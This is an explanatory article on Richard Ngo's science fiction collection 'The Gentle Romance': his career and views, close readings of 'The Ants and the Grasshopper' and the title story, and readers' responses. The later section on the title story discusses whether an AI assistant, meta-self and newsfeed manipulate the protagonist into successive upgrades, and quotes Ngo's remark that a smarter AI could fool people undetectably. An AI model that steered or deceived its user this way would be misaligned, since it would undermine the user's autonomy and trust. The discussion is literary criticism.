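# Richard Ngo's science fiction about AGI and the future

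## Ngo's fiction: where it appeared, why he writes it and how the book was received

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, also writes short science fiction about advanced AI and the people who live through its arrival. He has published stories online since mid-2023, and in December 2025 Encour Press published 22 stories as *The Gentle Romance: Stories of AI and Humanity*. They range from fables to hard science fiction that gives figures for fuel and speed, and many take place in futures where people can copy their minds, merge them with others or change them beyond recognition.

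Ngo described his career in a 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. He grew up between New Zealand and Vietnam and first read about AI in high school on LessWrong, an online forum where people had been arguing about the dangers of machine intelligence for years. He studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford, took a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge and became a research engineer at DeepMind in London. There he worked on early versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The AIs were mostly simulated robots that hopped or found their way through mazes.

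He then spent a year on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge, a subject he says was hardly a field at all. He focused on what people mean by AGI and what the arguments for existential risk from AI rest on. He next went to OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted a futurist on the staff and contacted him on Facebook. The two met regularly while Ngo worked there. Ngo has since resigned and does independent research, mainly on the idea that any intelligent agent consists of smaller agents that bargain and quarrel with one another. In 2026 the research organisation Resolution offered him a post and then withdrew the offer. Ngo wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that its leaders feared his public political opinions would make it harder to hire other people.

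### AGI, alignment, uploads and copies

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do. Rather than treat its arrival as a single event, Ngo prefers to ask how long a stretch of human work an AI can match, first ten seconds' worth, then a day's, then a month's. He expects that span to lengthen gradually over ten or fifteen years.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Ngo says this is difficult partly because nobody can yet state those goals precisely enough. He told Hsu's team that anyone who knew exactly which kind of goal to give an AI would already be most of the way to building that goal into it.

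An upload is a mind copied from a brain, or moved out of one, and run on computers. A copy is a second running instance of the same mind, human or AI. Once a mind is software, whoever runs the computer can duplicate it, pause it, restore an older version or delete it, as they could with a file. Two copies start with the same memories and diverge as they have different experiences. Someone can later merge them, replace one with the other or shut one down, and it is far from obvious whether shutting one down amounts to killing somebody.

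Ngo is tentative about his own future. When an interviewer asked where he saw himself in the far future, he objected to the assumption that there would be only one of him. He said he would stay on Earth to the extent that he identifies with his body, but might be in a data centre to the extent that he identifies with his brain states. If what matters is some core of his experience, that core could become part of a larger AI.

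The interviewer also asked Ngo about an old philosophical thought experiment, a teleporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Ngo said he would not use it and would wait for a machine that left the original alive. He saw no reason to want to be comfortable with a copy of himself being destroyed, since a rich future would let people avoid the choice. His characters do not always have that option, and in at least one of the stories new to the book, someone routinely deletes copies.

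### Where the stories appeared, and why fiction

Ngo publishes his fiction on his Substack blog, Narrative Ark, and has gathered much of it in a sequence of linked posts on LessWrong. Asimov Press, which publishes writing about science, ran the book's title story, "The Gentle Romance," with a subtitle about a journey "from AI assistant to full-virtuality" and a lesson about love. In a note to subscribers, reproduced in Reletter's directory entry for *Narrative Ark*, Ngo says he put more time and effort into this story than into any other.

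In *Stories*, his short introduction to the LessWrong sequence, Ngo sorts his fiction into three kinds and recommends a starting point for each:

- Traditional short stories, mostly about the human side of the future. He suggests "The Witness", in which a man wakes up in the future again and again.
- Vignettes and fables, which explore an idea more directly. Here he suggests "The Ants and the Grasshopper", a reworking of Aesop.
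- "AI autofiction", his name for stories told from the point of view of future AIs. These assume more technical knowledge, and the one to begin with is "Succession".

He says in the same place that he writes fiction because it "forces concreteness", first about the future itself and then about how people, or AIs, experience it.

Ngo's comments in the interview suggest why a researcher might want that. He thinks much of the talk about AI risk uses words nobody has defined precisely. He calls "p(doom)", the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe, ill-defined. He gives the example of uploading, which some people count as dying and others do not. Two people could therefore expect the same future and report very different odds of doom. Someone who writes a story about an uploaded man has to decide whether his family mourns him, who pays for the computer and what he feels when he wakes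 up.

Ngo also faults Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on the danger of AI, for reasoning as if the list of possible hypotheses were already fixed. Ngo thinks the hard part is coming up with the right hypothesis, and he suspects that nobody has done so yet. Inventing detailed worlds is one way to look for it, though this link between his theory of knowledge and his fiction is an interpretation. Ngo himself has made a narrower claim, that the question of what an identity is runs through both the book and his research, and that nobody can yet answer it on a technical level.

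Ngo told the interviewers that many of his stories take something familiar, such as a legal system, an economy, one person's psychology or a relationship between two people, and put it in a strange setting. He imagines a future in layers. Far out in space, minds may have become unrecognisable. Earth is closer to a preserve for normal life, where some groups live much as the Amish do now, each at the level of technology that suits them. He thinks this future is likely, and also good because it forces no one to change faster than they want to. He is most interested in the border between layers, where much more capable beings have to decide how to treat weaker ones. He compared this to how humans treat animals and how elites treat everyone else today, and called the second a good example of what to avoid.

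### The collection

Ngo announced the book in November 2025. He wrote in *Book Announcement* that most of its 22 stories are revised versions of the best ones he had posted online, and that their common theme is people's struggle to hold on to their identities while technology changes everything around them. According to the publisher's listing, NetGalley's *The Gentle Romance* (2025), the book came out on 12 December and is 224 pages long.

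"Succession" is set in the far future. Its narrator is a space probe that reaches a new galaxy after tens of millions of years, builds copies of itself out of a rocky planet and strips matter from a star to fuel the next wave of probes. Each kilogram of probe needs half a billion kilograms of antimatter. The narrator then meets an alien civilisation expanding in the same way from the other direction, helps to negotiate a treaty, and ends as an outdated celebrity who has installed social skills to tell its story. It works for posthumans, beings descended from human minds but changed far beyond present human limits. "Tinker" is set in the near future and features an AI that develops computer chips from proteins and carbon nanotubes.

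"Trojan Sky" is a horror story about a boy whose village lives among dangerous sights: certain animals, certain people and the night sky can take over the mind of anyone who looks at them for too long. He survives an exposure that should have ruined him and joins an older man who also seems immune. He then discovers that their immunity is a subtler form of the infection, which has been using them both to make more of its kind. He kills the man, stabs himself and looks up at the stars as he dies. Ngo told his interviewers that one of his stories, which he did not name, was an attempt at the closest thing to zombies that could physically exist, and the description fits "Trojan Sky".

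Three stories were new. "Lentando" takes place in a future inspired by *Accelerando*, Charles Stross's 2005 novel about a world changing too fast for humans to control. Both titles are musical terms, and Ngo's means slowing down. Its heroine, Liza, is a "zero-knowledge consultant" whose copies, all due for deletion, struggle to hold the world together. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Presumably clients can trust a consultant with their secrets if she will not exist afterwards. "The Biggest Short" follows two traders who make a fortune buying and selling reputations while trying to protect their own. In "Kuhn's Ladder", the inhabitants of a simulated utopia begin to notice glitches that seem designed to stay hidden. The title presumably refers to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who argued that scientific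 revolutions begin with anomalies the accepted theory cannot explain.

### Reception

The publisher's listing includes advance praise from two people. Hannu Rajaniemi, author of the novel *The Quantum Thief*, calls Ngo a gifted writer who knows real AI systems from the inside. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, where Ngo worked, says the stories push him to think bigger. Both endorsements were chosen to sell the book.

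Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had no such role. In *Rewarding sci-fi book*, an item in the Recomendo newsletter, he compared the collection to the anthologies he had read as a boy in the golden age of science fiction. He admired how its worlds stay consistent "many levels deep" and said it had more insights per page than any book he had read in a long while.

Deane Barker picked up the book because of that recommendation and gave up about three quarters of the way through. In a review also titled *The Gentle Romance*, he says he may have understood one story, about a worker who abuses his AI agents, but was not sure it had a larger point. He blames openings in the middle of the action, flowery prose, vague endings, and a habit of telling readers as little as possible so that they must work out the rest. He writes "I feel dumb about this", but his complaint is specific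 and concerns the same quality that Kelly enjoyed. A world worked out many levels deep and barely explained is a pleasure for people who have read a lot of science fiction but hard for others to follow.

The most detailed assessment comes from the blog Simply Thought, whose author received a free early copy and gave the book four out of five. *The Gentle Romance Book Review* compares Ngo to Arthur C. Clarke, for his realism and for his lack of humour. The reviewer liked "Tinker" and "Succession" best because the engineering is realistic and the numbers add up, but found "Trojan Sky" slow and alien. The reviewer also thought that the opening story, "From the Archives", dragged and spent a long time describing a world that soon ended. Putting that story first cannot have helped readers like Barker. The reviewer recommends the book above all to people outside AI, as a guide to what insiders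 expect, but admits to having already held most of those expectations. Readers who take it for granted that minds will fork and merge by the million can follow Ngo's unexplained openings easily.

The praise for the engineering is mostly deserved, though Ngo needed some help from the first readers of "Succession". One pointed out that swinging round a black hole at rest in its galaxy would change the probe's direction but not its speed. Ngo had been thinking of an engine burn close to the hole, where the same fuel gives the probe far more energy, and he corrected the wording. Another asked why the probe has to build a giant telescope to receive its software when data weighs almost nothing. Ngo conceded that this was probably a mistake, then gladly adopted a third reader's suggestion that the telescope also receives better strategies discovered after the launch.

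Some readers also wonder whether Ngo's futures are too optimistic. In January 2026, a Goodreads reader named Esben called the stories realistic, "albeit very optimistic". That description fits the title story better than "Trojan Sky", and the Simply Thought reviewer noticed that many of the narrators are minds at someone else's mercy. When his interviewers raised a similar point, Ngo replied that he finds the worst outcomes plausible, including human extinction, and sometimes wonders whether he should sound gloomier. He said that he is a fairly happy person by temperament and does not want people to try to shape the world while paralysed by fear.

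Ngo may not write short stories for much longer. When he announced the book, he wrote that static text would probably soon stop being the best way to tell a story, and that he wanted to work out what should replace it. A commenter on "Trojan Sky" suggested that his stories would suit AI-generated video because slightly uncanny visuals wouldn't hurt them. Another replied that many viewers would leave as soon as they recognised the video as AI-generated. Ngo also promised a few more text stories, including his most ambitious so far. Around the end of May 2026, Reletter still listed the book announcement as the latest of Narrative Ark's 26 issues, so none of the promised stories had appeared there in the first six months after the announcement.

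## "The Ants and the Grasshopper": helping others, from a fable to the end of the universe

In Aesop's fable, a grasshopper that made music all summer goes hungry when the cold comes and begs some ants for food, but they refuse. In the Library of Congress's version, *The Ants & the Grasshopper*, the ants tell it to dance, and the moral is that there is a time for work and a time for play.

*The ants and the grasshopper* (Ngo, 2023) opens with the same scene, then retells it about a dozen times, changing what the grasshopper has done or how the ants reply. Most of the retellings expose a fault in the one before. By the end the characters are machines competing for galaxies. The story has 463 points on LessWrong, more than any other entry in the forum's *Parables & Fables* list.

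Ngo credits Aesop, Søren Kierkegaard and Robin Hanson, among others. Kierkegaard, a Danish philosopher, supplied the form. Kierkegaard, in *Fear and Trembling*, describes a man who has loved since childhood the Bible story in which God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, then provides a ram to kill instead. The man imagines the journey four times. It always begins early in the morning, and it always goes wrong in a way the Bible does not mention:

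- Abraham pretends that the killing is his own wish, so that Isaac will lose faith in his father rather than in God.
- Abraham kills the ram and goes home, but never feels joy again.
- Abraham begs God to forgive him for having been willing to do it, and cannot see how God could.
- Isaac sees his father's hand clench in despair, loses his faith and never tells anyone.

The man understands Abraham no better at the end. His four versions could come in almost any order, whereas Ngo's build an argument.

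### Should the ants feed the grasshopper?

Ngo begins close to Aesop. The grasshopper admits that it sang and danced all summer, and the ants turn away in disgust.

Ngo then gives the ants a better reason to refuse. They feel sorry for the grasshopper, but say that feeding it "sets up the wrong incentives". If idle creatures can count on a meal, more will be idle, and one winter there will not be enough food for everyone. Refusing one beggar now could therefore save many lives later. In the next retelling, the ants act on the same reasoning and feel proud of being too clever to help. The argument is as strong as before, but the reader has a new reason to suspect that the ants like it because it lets them keep the food.

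In the next version, the grasshopper stored food but lost it in a flash flood. The argument about incentives is much weaker, since refusing to help cannot prevent bad luck. The ants feed the grasshopper well, it tells others, and soon hundreds of creatures arrive with tragic stories, some of them false. The ants cannot feed them all and have to post guards.

So the ants start checking claims. Fraudsters improve, and the paperwork grows. Other creatures move their food into large shared storehouses that can handle the forms, so one careless manager can now ruin many of them. Several storehouses fail in the same year, and the ants almost run out of food making up the loss. They regulate the storehouses and levy taxes to pay for it. Each step is a sensible repair of the last, but eventually the ants grow no food at all, and some become corrupt or tyrannical.

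This history turns out to be part of a speech. The ants conclude that they must limit their own power and therefore cannot give the grasshopper anything, the same outcome as in Aesop. They go back to work pleased with such "legible and defensible" reasons.

One reader rejected the slide into bureaucracy and wrote a version in which the ants feed anyone who is hungry without asking why. That leaves very little fraud to detect, and anyone who wants luxuries still has to work for them. This is a fair reply, because most of the paperwork in Ngo's version comes from sorting the deserving from the undeserving. But the reader also gave the ants one and a half times as much food as everyone needs, while Ngo's ants run short before they have checked any claims.

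### The secret gift

Ngo then has one ant brush past the grasshopper and offer to bring it food at dusk. "We can preserve the law and still forgive the deviation," it whispers, a line one reader recognised from Orson Scott Card's novel *Speaker for the Dead*. The ant breaks the rule once without changing it. Because the gift is secret, it does not attract the crowd that open generosity did, though others would find out if many ants did the same.

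Readers disagreed with Ngo about where this scene belongs. In the June 2023 text it follows the ants' pride in their cleverness. One reader remembered seeing it later, after the speech about centralised power, and Ngo confirmed that he had moved it. He did so partly because a grasshopper ruined by a flood has committed no "deviation" to forgive. He also wanted to go straight from the ants' government to a war, because the early versions are about individuals and the later ones are about systems.

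A later reviewer asked Ngo to put it back. The reviewer thought the line mattered most once the ants had built a grotesque and perhaps necessary system, because someone inside it who knows the particular case can still act kindly. On the missing deviation, the reviewer suggested that the grasshopper might have been a little lazy as well as unlucky. Ngo thought about this on and off for several years, agreed, and restored the scene to its later place.

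Ngo was right to have the ant bring the food after the speech. Early in the story, the ant is merely kinder than its neighbours. By the end of the speech, it has heard the best case for refusing and may well accept it, but it helps anyway.

### Locusts

Ngo returns to the plain refusal and follows the grasshopper as it leaves. It huddles with other grasshoppers for warmth. Hunger pushes the serotonin in their brains past a threshold, and they turn into locusts. The swarm half-remembers the ants, finds them, kills them and eats their stores.

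This transformation also happens in nature. Michigan Public (2019) describes how locusts become shy, solitary and green again once a drought ends. Ngo's swarm is therefore the same species as the grasshoppers, not a more wicked one. The ants had worked out how feeding the idle might harm them, but hadn't considered what starving grasshoppers might do.

In the next version, the ants know about locusts, so they attack the grasshopper together instead of answering it. They lose a dozen of their own and carry the body home for their queen to eat. They don't consider that feeding the grasshopper might also have prevented the swarm. One of the people Ngo credits is an online writer who had retold the fable of the frog and the scorpion in the same branching way. In one of those versions, the frog drowns the scorpion pre-emptively and calls it self-defence.

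### The race for the galaxies

The grasshopper, now a beaten rival of the ants, next offers the excuse that the age of heroes is over and the future belongs to those with the best logistics. The setting then becomes cosmic, and the grasshopper is the last of the humans who chose individual freedom. It says that in "the dreamtime", when the galaxies were empty, it spent its resources on laughter and love. The ants have given up everything for a collective cause, and they are nothing like the benign hivemind (a group of minds joined into one) in "The Gentle Romance". They say they must expand as fast and as far as possible, but they do not know what they will eventually do with what they collect.

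Both halves of this conversation come from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He calls our era the dreamtime, a brief period in which people are rich enough to hold beliefs and follow customs that do not help them survive. In *Earth: A Status Report*, he is grateful to live in such a rich time and accepts that competition will keep changing his descendants, including their values.

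The race comes from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Hanson imagines self-replicating probes that land at an "oasis", such as a star, grow a colony there and launch more probes. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star from light years away, so whoever arrives first keeps it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each colony at the frontier launches 1,000 probes and one in 100 survives the trip, so each colony founds ten more. A colony could trade some of those ten for speed, for instance by launching earlier with fewer probes. Colonists who do this pull ahead, and their descendants become the new frontier. The pressure to go faster stops only when each colony founds one successor on average, because then it has no surplus to trade. Nobody has to want this outcome for it to happen, because colonists who stop to sing fall behind the frontier.

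Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, covered the same subject for general readers and warned that "the future is not an inspirational story". But his conclusion holds only if colonists' values vary or mutate, colonies are free to act on them, and the race lasts long enough for the fastest to take over the front. Hanson calls these assumptions reasonable, but not the only reasonable ones. The grasshopper leaves out these conditions when it says that the universe can never reward anything except efficient colonisation.

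Ngo's own view is less extreme than his grasshopper's. Replying to readers, he called Hanson's argument a useful first approximation and doubted that the reachable universe is big enough for small inefficiencies to lose a civilisation much territory. Space is expanding and carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race to claim them will end. Instructions to build happy lives afterwards would add almost nothing to a probe's weight. A civilisation that loved singing could race like the ants and sing later, provided its goals survived billions of years of copying.

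In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can Goodness Compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the hardest case is "locust-like" values, which aim only at growing and consuming as fast as possible. Ngo's cosmic ants seem to have such values until the last scene, when they turn out to be saving up for something.

Before that scene, Ngo tries a version in technical language. The grasshopper is a "starhopper", a probe carrying a record of human values, and bracketed specifications interrupt every phrase. The narrator gives up mid-sentence, saying "No, that's not it."

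### The final trade

On the frozen surface of a dead planet, the grasshopper offers the ants a trade "under timeless decision-theoretic protocols", and they accept. It helps them harvest the energy it has hidden around the planet, which makes the work slightly faster, and lets them search its mind for computing shortcuts that might improve their next probes. In return, they store its mind in compressed form. Once the expansion reaches its physical limits, the ants will begin to build the minds and societies that all their striving was for, and run the grasshopper again in a tiny corner of a computer made of stars.

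The problem is that the ants get their share now but only have to keep their side of the deal aeons later, when the grasshopper cannot punish them for cheating. To use invented numbers, suppose the ants would finish the race with 100 units of resources if they took the planet by force. The grasshopper's help gives them a small head start that adds 3 units by the end, and storing and running its mind uses 1.

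| | Grasshopper helps | Grasshopper refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ants would keep the promise | 102 | 100 |
| Ants would break the promise | 103 | 100 |

An ordinary reasoner considers what each action will cause from now on. When the debt falls due, the ants already have their 3 units. Repaying it would take 1 unit and gain them nothing, so they delete the grasshopper and keep 103. But if the grasshopper can work out in advance that they will do this, it has no reason to help, and the ants end with 100.

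Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent should choose as though it were settling the result of its own reasoning everywhere that result matters, including in the mind of anyone who predicts it. The ants' decision at the end of the universe is also the decision the grasshopper foresees on the frozen planet. They can therefore keep their promise and have 102, or break it and have 100. They cannot count on 103, which they would get only if the grasshopper misjudged them.

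If the probe predicts correctly with probability *p* and helps only those it expects to keep their promise, promise-keepers average 100 + 2*p* and promise-breakers average 100 + 3(1 − *p*). Keeping the promise is therefore better only when *p* is above 60 per cent. A starving probe may not be able to predict a far more intelligent civilisation's behaviour that accurately, particularly if the civilisation has a motive to look honest.

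One reader wrote a sequel about this. As soon as the ants have taken the grasshopper apart, one of them orders the others to delete it. Another protests that they traded fairly under timeless terms. The first replies that this universe has time, and asks whether the grasshopper is going to sue. In a second sequel, the grasshopper wakes up in agony because the ants had also promised to torture anyone who joined them after a certain date. This is a joke but also a serious objection, because the reasoning that makes an agent keep its bargains can also make it carry out its threats, and neither requires kindness.

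A LessWrong reviewer also valued the story for conveying, without clichés, how it feels to follow a decision rule in a hard case or to watch someone else follow it. People can work out the rule's implications in the abstract and still have little idea of this feeling, which the reviewer thought fiction could supply. The table above, for instance, shows why the ants should help, but not what it is like to lie in storage while the stars go out.

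### Rescue or defeat?

Ngo meant the grasshopper to live again. When one reader thought the ending meant that the ants had consumed the grasshopper and merely remembered it, Ngo said he hadn't intended this and edited the passage. It now says that the grasshopper is waiting "to be run again, as it had bargained for", and the last line is "Waiting for summer."

In the fable's terms, summer might come when the universe is coldest. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković point out that a joule of energy allows more computation as the universe cools, by a factor of up to 10³⁰. A civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should therefore gather its materials early and then wait. One reader replied that any plan lasting trillions of years might fail, so some resources should always be used for living now. Another answered that this does not follow, because if twice the resources are always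 twice as good, then either the risk is high enough to use everything today or the return is high enough to save it all.

Ngo also told readers that helping can take very few resources when it only means storing a mind until the expansion is over. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky explains why this does not guarantee help. To leave Earth its sunlight, a superintelligence that had enclosed the Sun would have to give up about one part in two billion of the energy it collected. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune would be $77.18, and he does not send that much to everyone who asks.

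Ngo's grasshopper escapes this problem because it has something to sell. The ending rescues it if the ants are honest and a mind they restart is still the same individual. But the ending looks more like a defeat as an answer to the question Aesop raised. The grasshopper at the start had no hidden energy or useful shortcuts, so the cosmic ants would have no reason to trade with it. Only the ant at dusk helps a grasshopper that has broken the rules and has nothing to offer.

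The story upset one reader who helps decide which newcomers may join LessWrong and has turned away good people to protect the site. This reader had once looked forward to a time after advanced AI arrived when everyone could stop striving, and now feared that the pressure to expand might never ease.

A LessWrong user called c.trout refused to accept the race and answered Ngo two weeks later with more parables, *A few more ants and grasshoppers*. In one, the ants' endless growth has caused a winter lasting thousands of years, and the grasshopper argues that its carnivals had been a safe way to use up the surplus. In another, the ants say that letting the appetite for growth carry them across the stars is their best chance of getting what they value, while the grasshopper thinks they are more likely to destroy what they love or become something they despise. In the last, the grasshopper joins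 ants who are unhappy in their own economy, and together they confine that economy to guarding against most possible winters, though each new generation has to keep watch over it.

Commenters were unconvinced. One did not believe the unhappy ants would manage to coordinate. Another thought Ngo had been fair to the ants but called c.trout's ants strawmen because they pass up obvious chances to cooperate. This commenter also said that a society without growth would have to suppress everyone who wanted growth. In reply, c.trout asked for a comparison of the odds, arguing that a watchful society might last between a hundred thousand and a million years, which could be worth more than a far less certain attempt to win the universe once and for all.

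## "The Gentle Romance": becoming posthuman one step at a time

"The Gentle Romance", which Asimov Press published on 19 January 2025, follows an unnamed man from a lonely near future to just before humanity leaves for the stars. By then he has no body and belongs to a hivemind. Ngo breaks the change into so many small steps that none seems drastic. Readers disagree about whether the man survives them or something else replaces him.

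At the start, he is a programmer who wears augmented reality glasses but leaves their AI assistant off, because he hates the thought of it watching and judging him as people do. Each app has its own AI, though, and their quirks annoy him so much that he gives in and turns the assistant on. It can use everything the glasses have recorded, and he soon finds it easier to talk to than people.

He and his assistant argue about the future. He thinks that ending poverty would only give more people a life like his, with a good salary and nothing to do but kill time. The assistant expects people in a richer world to work on loneliness too. It says that by the time humans settle other solar systems, they will be living in virtual worlds and will no longer identify with their bodies. He bets that these posthumans will be disgusted by their primitive ancestors. "You'll look back and love your current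 self," it replies, and tells him to wait and see.

### From the glasses to the implant

A college friend he once had a crush on prompts the next step. He tries to impress her with jokes supplied by his assistant, but she answers faster because hers sends her flashes of colour and shape instead of words. He worries about subliminal messages, then goes home and learns the system anyway. Within a month he rarely needs text except for exact facts. Half a dozen images can give him the whole arc of a story, and a pattern beside each friend reminds him of their last few conversations. He becomes good company and joins a book club. The drawback is that he lets the assistant label his world in a code he takes in too quickly to check, though he could still go back to text.

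At work he now receives more information than he has time to think about, so he finds a service that predicts what he would conclude after longer reflection. Whenever he solves a problem, it asks which summary would have been most useful to an earlier version of himself. Once it has enough answers, it starts to predict them. At first it predicts things a few minutes ahead, such as what he will order for lunch. Later it tells him what he will wish he had spent the day on.

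He resents the voice, which sounds arrogant and calls him an idiot, as he often calls himself. For a few days he records only gentle messages. The model becomes kinder, which makes it easier for him to be kind to himself. He names it his meta-self and sends it to meetings, where it often settles matters with other people's meta-selves without involving him. He can stop using it, but by then others are making decisions on the assumption that it speaks for him.

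The meta-self still sometimes rambles about things the man doesn't understand, and he suspects that something alien lies underneath. Then his newsfeed highlights a new machine that reads thoughts with ultrasound, and he buys one immediately. He can switch the scanner off, but while it runs he has no private thoughts, and the meta-self can work from his brain activity. It gives separate voices to his wishes to be respected, to be good and to be desired, and he learns to talk to each. He also finds more shame than he expected and a good deal of hidden anger. Ngo credits Richard Schwartz, the psychotherapist who developed Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats a mind as a family of parts. The scenes also fit Ngo's research on minds as groups of smaller agents.

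He meets Elena at a book club event and asks her out after his meta-self prompts him. When the first date leaves him frightened, he uses the scanner to trace the fear back to a girl who called him a creep and a woman who stood him up. He decides he is tougher now and calls Elena again. The meta-self plays almost exactly the role Ngo described in the Manifold interview, where he said that AI and human partners should complement each other in romance, with the AIs ideally acting as "wingman".

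A better scanner later records individual neurons, so he can run copies of parts of his mind instead of predictions. He worries that the copies know what is happening and fear being shut down. He would feel better if he could keep their memories, but that requires an implant that can write to his brain as well as read it. He thinks about it for weeks before having the surgery. The implant lets him live two streams of experience at once and remember both. It also gives a machine the power to edit his memory, though its safeguards make him check every edit two or three times.

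### Out of the body, and back to "he"

Over the next decade, the meta-self grows until it fills hundreds of processors and his brain is only a small, slow component of it. He feels more alive when his body is asleep. He and Elena, now married, decide to leave their bodies behind. They hold hands in a hospital while their bodies "drift into a final sleep", and he barely notices the transition.

As software, they can share almost every memory and emotion. After a few months they no longer want the remaining separation, so they hold a second wedding and merge. Ngo calls the merged mind "ze", a gender-neutral pronoun. Ze gains a companion in every thought but loses the privacy that two people have from each other. To have children, ze runs zir mind backwards to two infancies and combines them in three ways. The children learn physics by launching rockets through simulated solar systems, play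 in four dimensions and soon live in places that their parent cannot understand.

Zir friends are meanwhile merging into a hivemind, though each keeps an identity within it. Ze holds back because part of zir has always wanted to be exceptional. Then ze realises that ze wanted to be exceptional in order to find somewhere to belong, and spends more and more time in the hivemind. Billions of other people keep their bodies or upload without merging.

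When a call goes out for volunteers to colonise the stars, the hivemind cannot agree. For the first time, it temporarily splits up so that each original member can choose, and the protagonist's pronoun changes from "ze" back to "he". Alone in his mind for the first time in decades, he wonders how he ever bore it. He has no doubt about what to choose, and he knows Elena will feel the same. He thinks of the cynical young man he used to be and tells him, "I love you". The story breaks off mid-thought, as he considers how much further he will go.

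The assistant was therefore right about the virtual worlds, the journey to other stars and the love. Ngo seems to have prepared for this ending in the scene where the man records gentle messages, because that is where the man first learns to speak kindly to an earlier self. The epigraph supports this reading. In it, Walt Whitman is crossing a river by ferry and thinking about the people who will cross it years later, while Ngo's hero looks back from the future at who he used to be.

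### The model, and a year of revision

Ngo names Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", published in the American science fiction magazine *Analog* in April 1989, as an inspiration. The story begins near Mount Rainier with a romance between a man who works with computers and a woman who works with trees. Leveau-Vallier (2016), in *The Gentle Seduction*, describes how she accepts headbands, microscopic robots, rejuvenation and immortality one at a time. Each worries her until she tries it, and then "it just didn't seem to matter". The publisher's blurb for Stiegler's collection *The Gentle Seduction* (1990) presents technology itself as the seducer.

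Ngo kept the progression by small steps but gave his hero an AI companion with views about where he is going. Stiegler's heroine has tools but no such adviser, and a Goodreads reader pointed out in January 2026 that Stiegler never mentions AI. One LessWrong reader thought the two stories should swap titles. In this reading, Stiegler's story is the romance, since the gifts come from a man who loves the heroine and whom she appreciates too late, and Ngo's is the seduction, since algorithms coax a couple into killing themselves.

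Ngo usually starts a story without a plot, but this time Stiegler had given him a rough idea of one. He wrote most of the story a little over a year before it appeared, then sent the draft to friends. One left about 50 comments that just said "like what?" on passages that were too abstract. Ngo found these extremely valuable, but said they almost broke his will to finish. Answering most of them took him about a year. An editor at Asimov Press then toned down some overwrought passages.

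One reader who knew most of Ngo's fiction found "The Gentle Romance" more concrete than usual. Another felt they were at its "zeroeth stage" because they already relied so heavily on Claude Sonnet, an AI model, as a second brain. The story's detail also gave critics specifics to examine, such as who suggested the brain scanner.

### Is he a puppet?

Several readers found the early stages dystopian. One described the man as a puppet who would inevitably lose the ability to think for himself if he asked an AI about every difficulty. "The Gentle Romance" reminded this reader of "The Whispering Earring", which Scott Alexander posted on his blog in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012). In that story, a small topaz earring gives its wearer advice, beginning with "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it.

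*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring*, a 2026 essay, recounts that the earring is never wrong about what will make its wearer happiest. It starts with large decisions and ends up directing individual movements. Of 274 recorded wearers, none regretted following its advice, and most became rich and beloved, but the thinking parts of their brains had wasted away. Ngo's hero also hears a voice "whispering in his ear", although Ngo does not list Alexander among his inspirations.

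To judge whether the man is a puppet, it helps to know who prompts each step and whether he can reverse it. Ngo doesn't always say, so some entries in the last column are inferences.

| Step | What prompts it | Can he go back? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | His annoyance with the separate apps | Yes |
| Language of images | A friend who is better at conversation | Yes |
| Meta-self | Too much information at work | Yes, at a cost |
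| Brain scanner | An item in his newsfeed | Yes |
| Implant | His concern for his copies | With difficulty |
| Leaving the body | A joint decision with Elena | No |
| Merging with Elena | Their wish to be closer | Yes, as the ending shows |
| Hivemind | Friends who have already joined | Yes, as the ending shows |

The assistant never explicitly proposes an upgrade. The man has his own reasons for each one, and he takes weeks to decide on the implant. The moderator who selected the story for LessWrong's front page defended it on these grounds, arguing that the characters can reflect before every step and that, although they feel some pressure to keep up with others, no boss threatens to fire them if they refuse.

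But the newsfeed's recommendation of the scanner is suspicious. It comes just as he begins to distrust the mind behind his meta-self, and buying the scanner settles his doubts by giving the system access to his brain. Ngo never says who runs the feed or the assistant. One reader would be halfway comfortable with such software only if it worked offline, under the user's control, and perhaps not even then. Strikingly, the man never turns back, though he has many chances to.

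Ngo told his interviewers that people may trust an AI less as it becomes more intelligent, because it could be fooling them and they would have no way of knowing. He compared two versions of Facebook, one that steers him towards things he is glad to have seen and one that keeps him scrolling. The man in the story could not easily tell which of these his assistant resembles.

The 2026 essay defends even the earring. It argues that if a wearer's memories, tastes and loves continue after their brain has withered, the earring must be running them, so it may have uploaded the wearer. The essay's author takes stimulants for ADHD and fully identifies with the more capable person the drugs produce. On this view, handing over a task can make people more themselves, and the earring's opening warning is a form of informed consent.

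A reply to the LessWrong version of *Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* identifies a weakness in this argument. The earring makes better decisions than its wearer would have made in pursuit of the same goals, and a device that achieves someone's goals better than they can is not an upload of them. Commenters on another post, *Sadly the whispering earring*, draw the same contrast between the earring and a jewel in Greg Egan's science fiction, which sits in the head and learns to copy the brain's activity exactly, until it can take over.

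Ngo's hero starts with something close to the earring and ends with something close to the jewel. The first meta-self is an outside system that gives him better answers than he could work out in the time he has. He runs copies of his own mind only after the neuron-level scans. By then, the outside system's advice has shaped his wishes for years, including his wish for the next upgrade. If anything took him over, it probably did so during those years, well before he went to the hospital.

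### Do he and Elena die?

Some readers see the hospital scene as plainly a double suicide. One said that the minds that carry on are at best copies, which may be like the couple in every respect without being the same two people. Another, writing on Asimov Press's Substack, brought up the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its planks are replaced one by one. This reader objected that if someone takes a boat apart piece by piece and builds a house from the planks, the result is certainly not the same ship.

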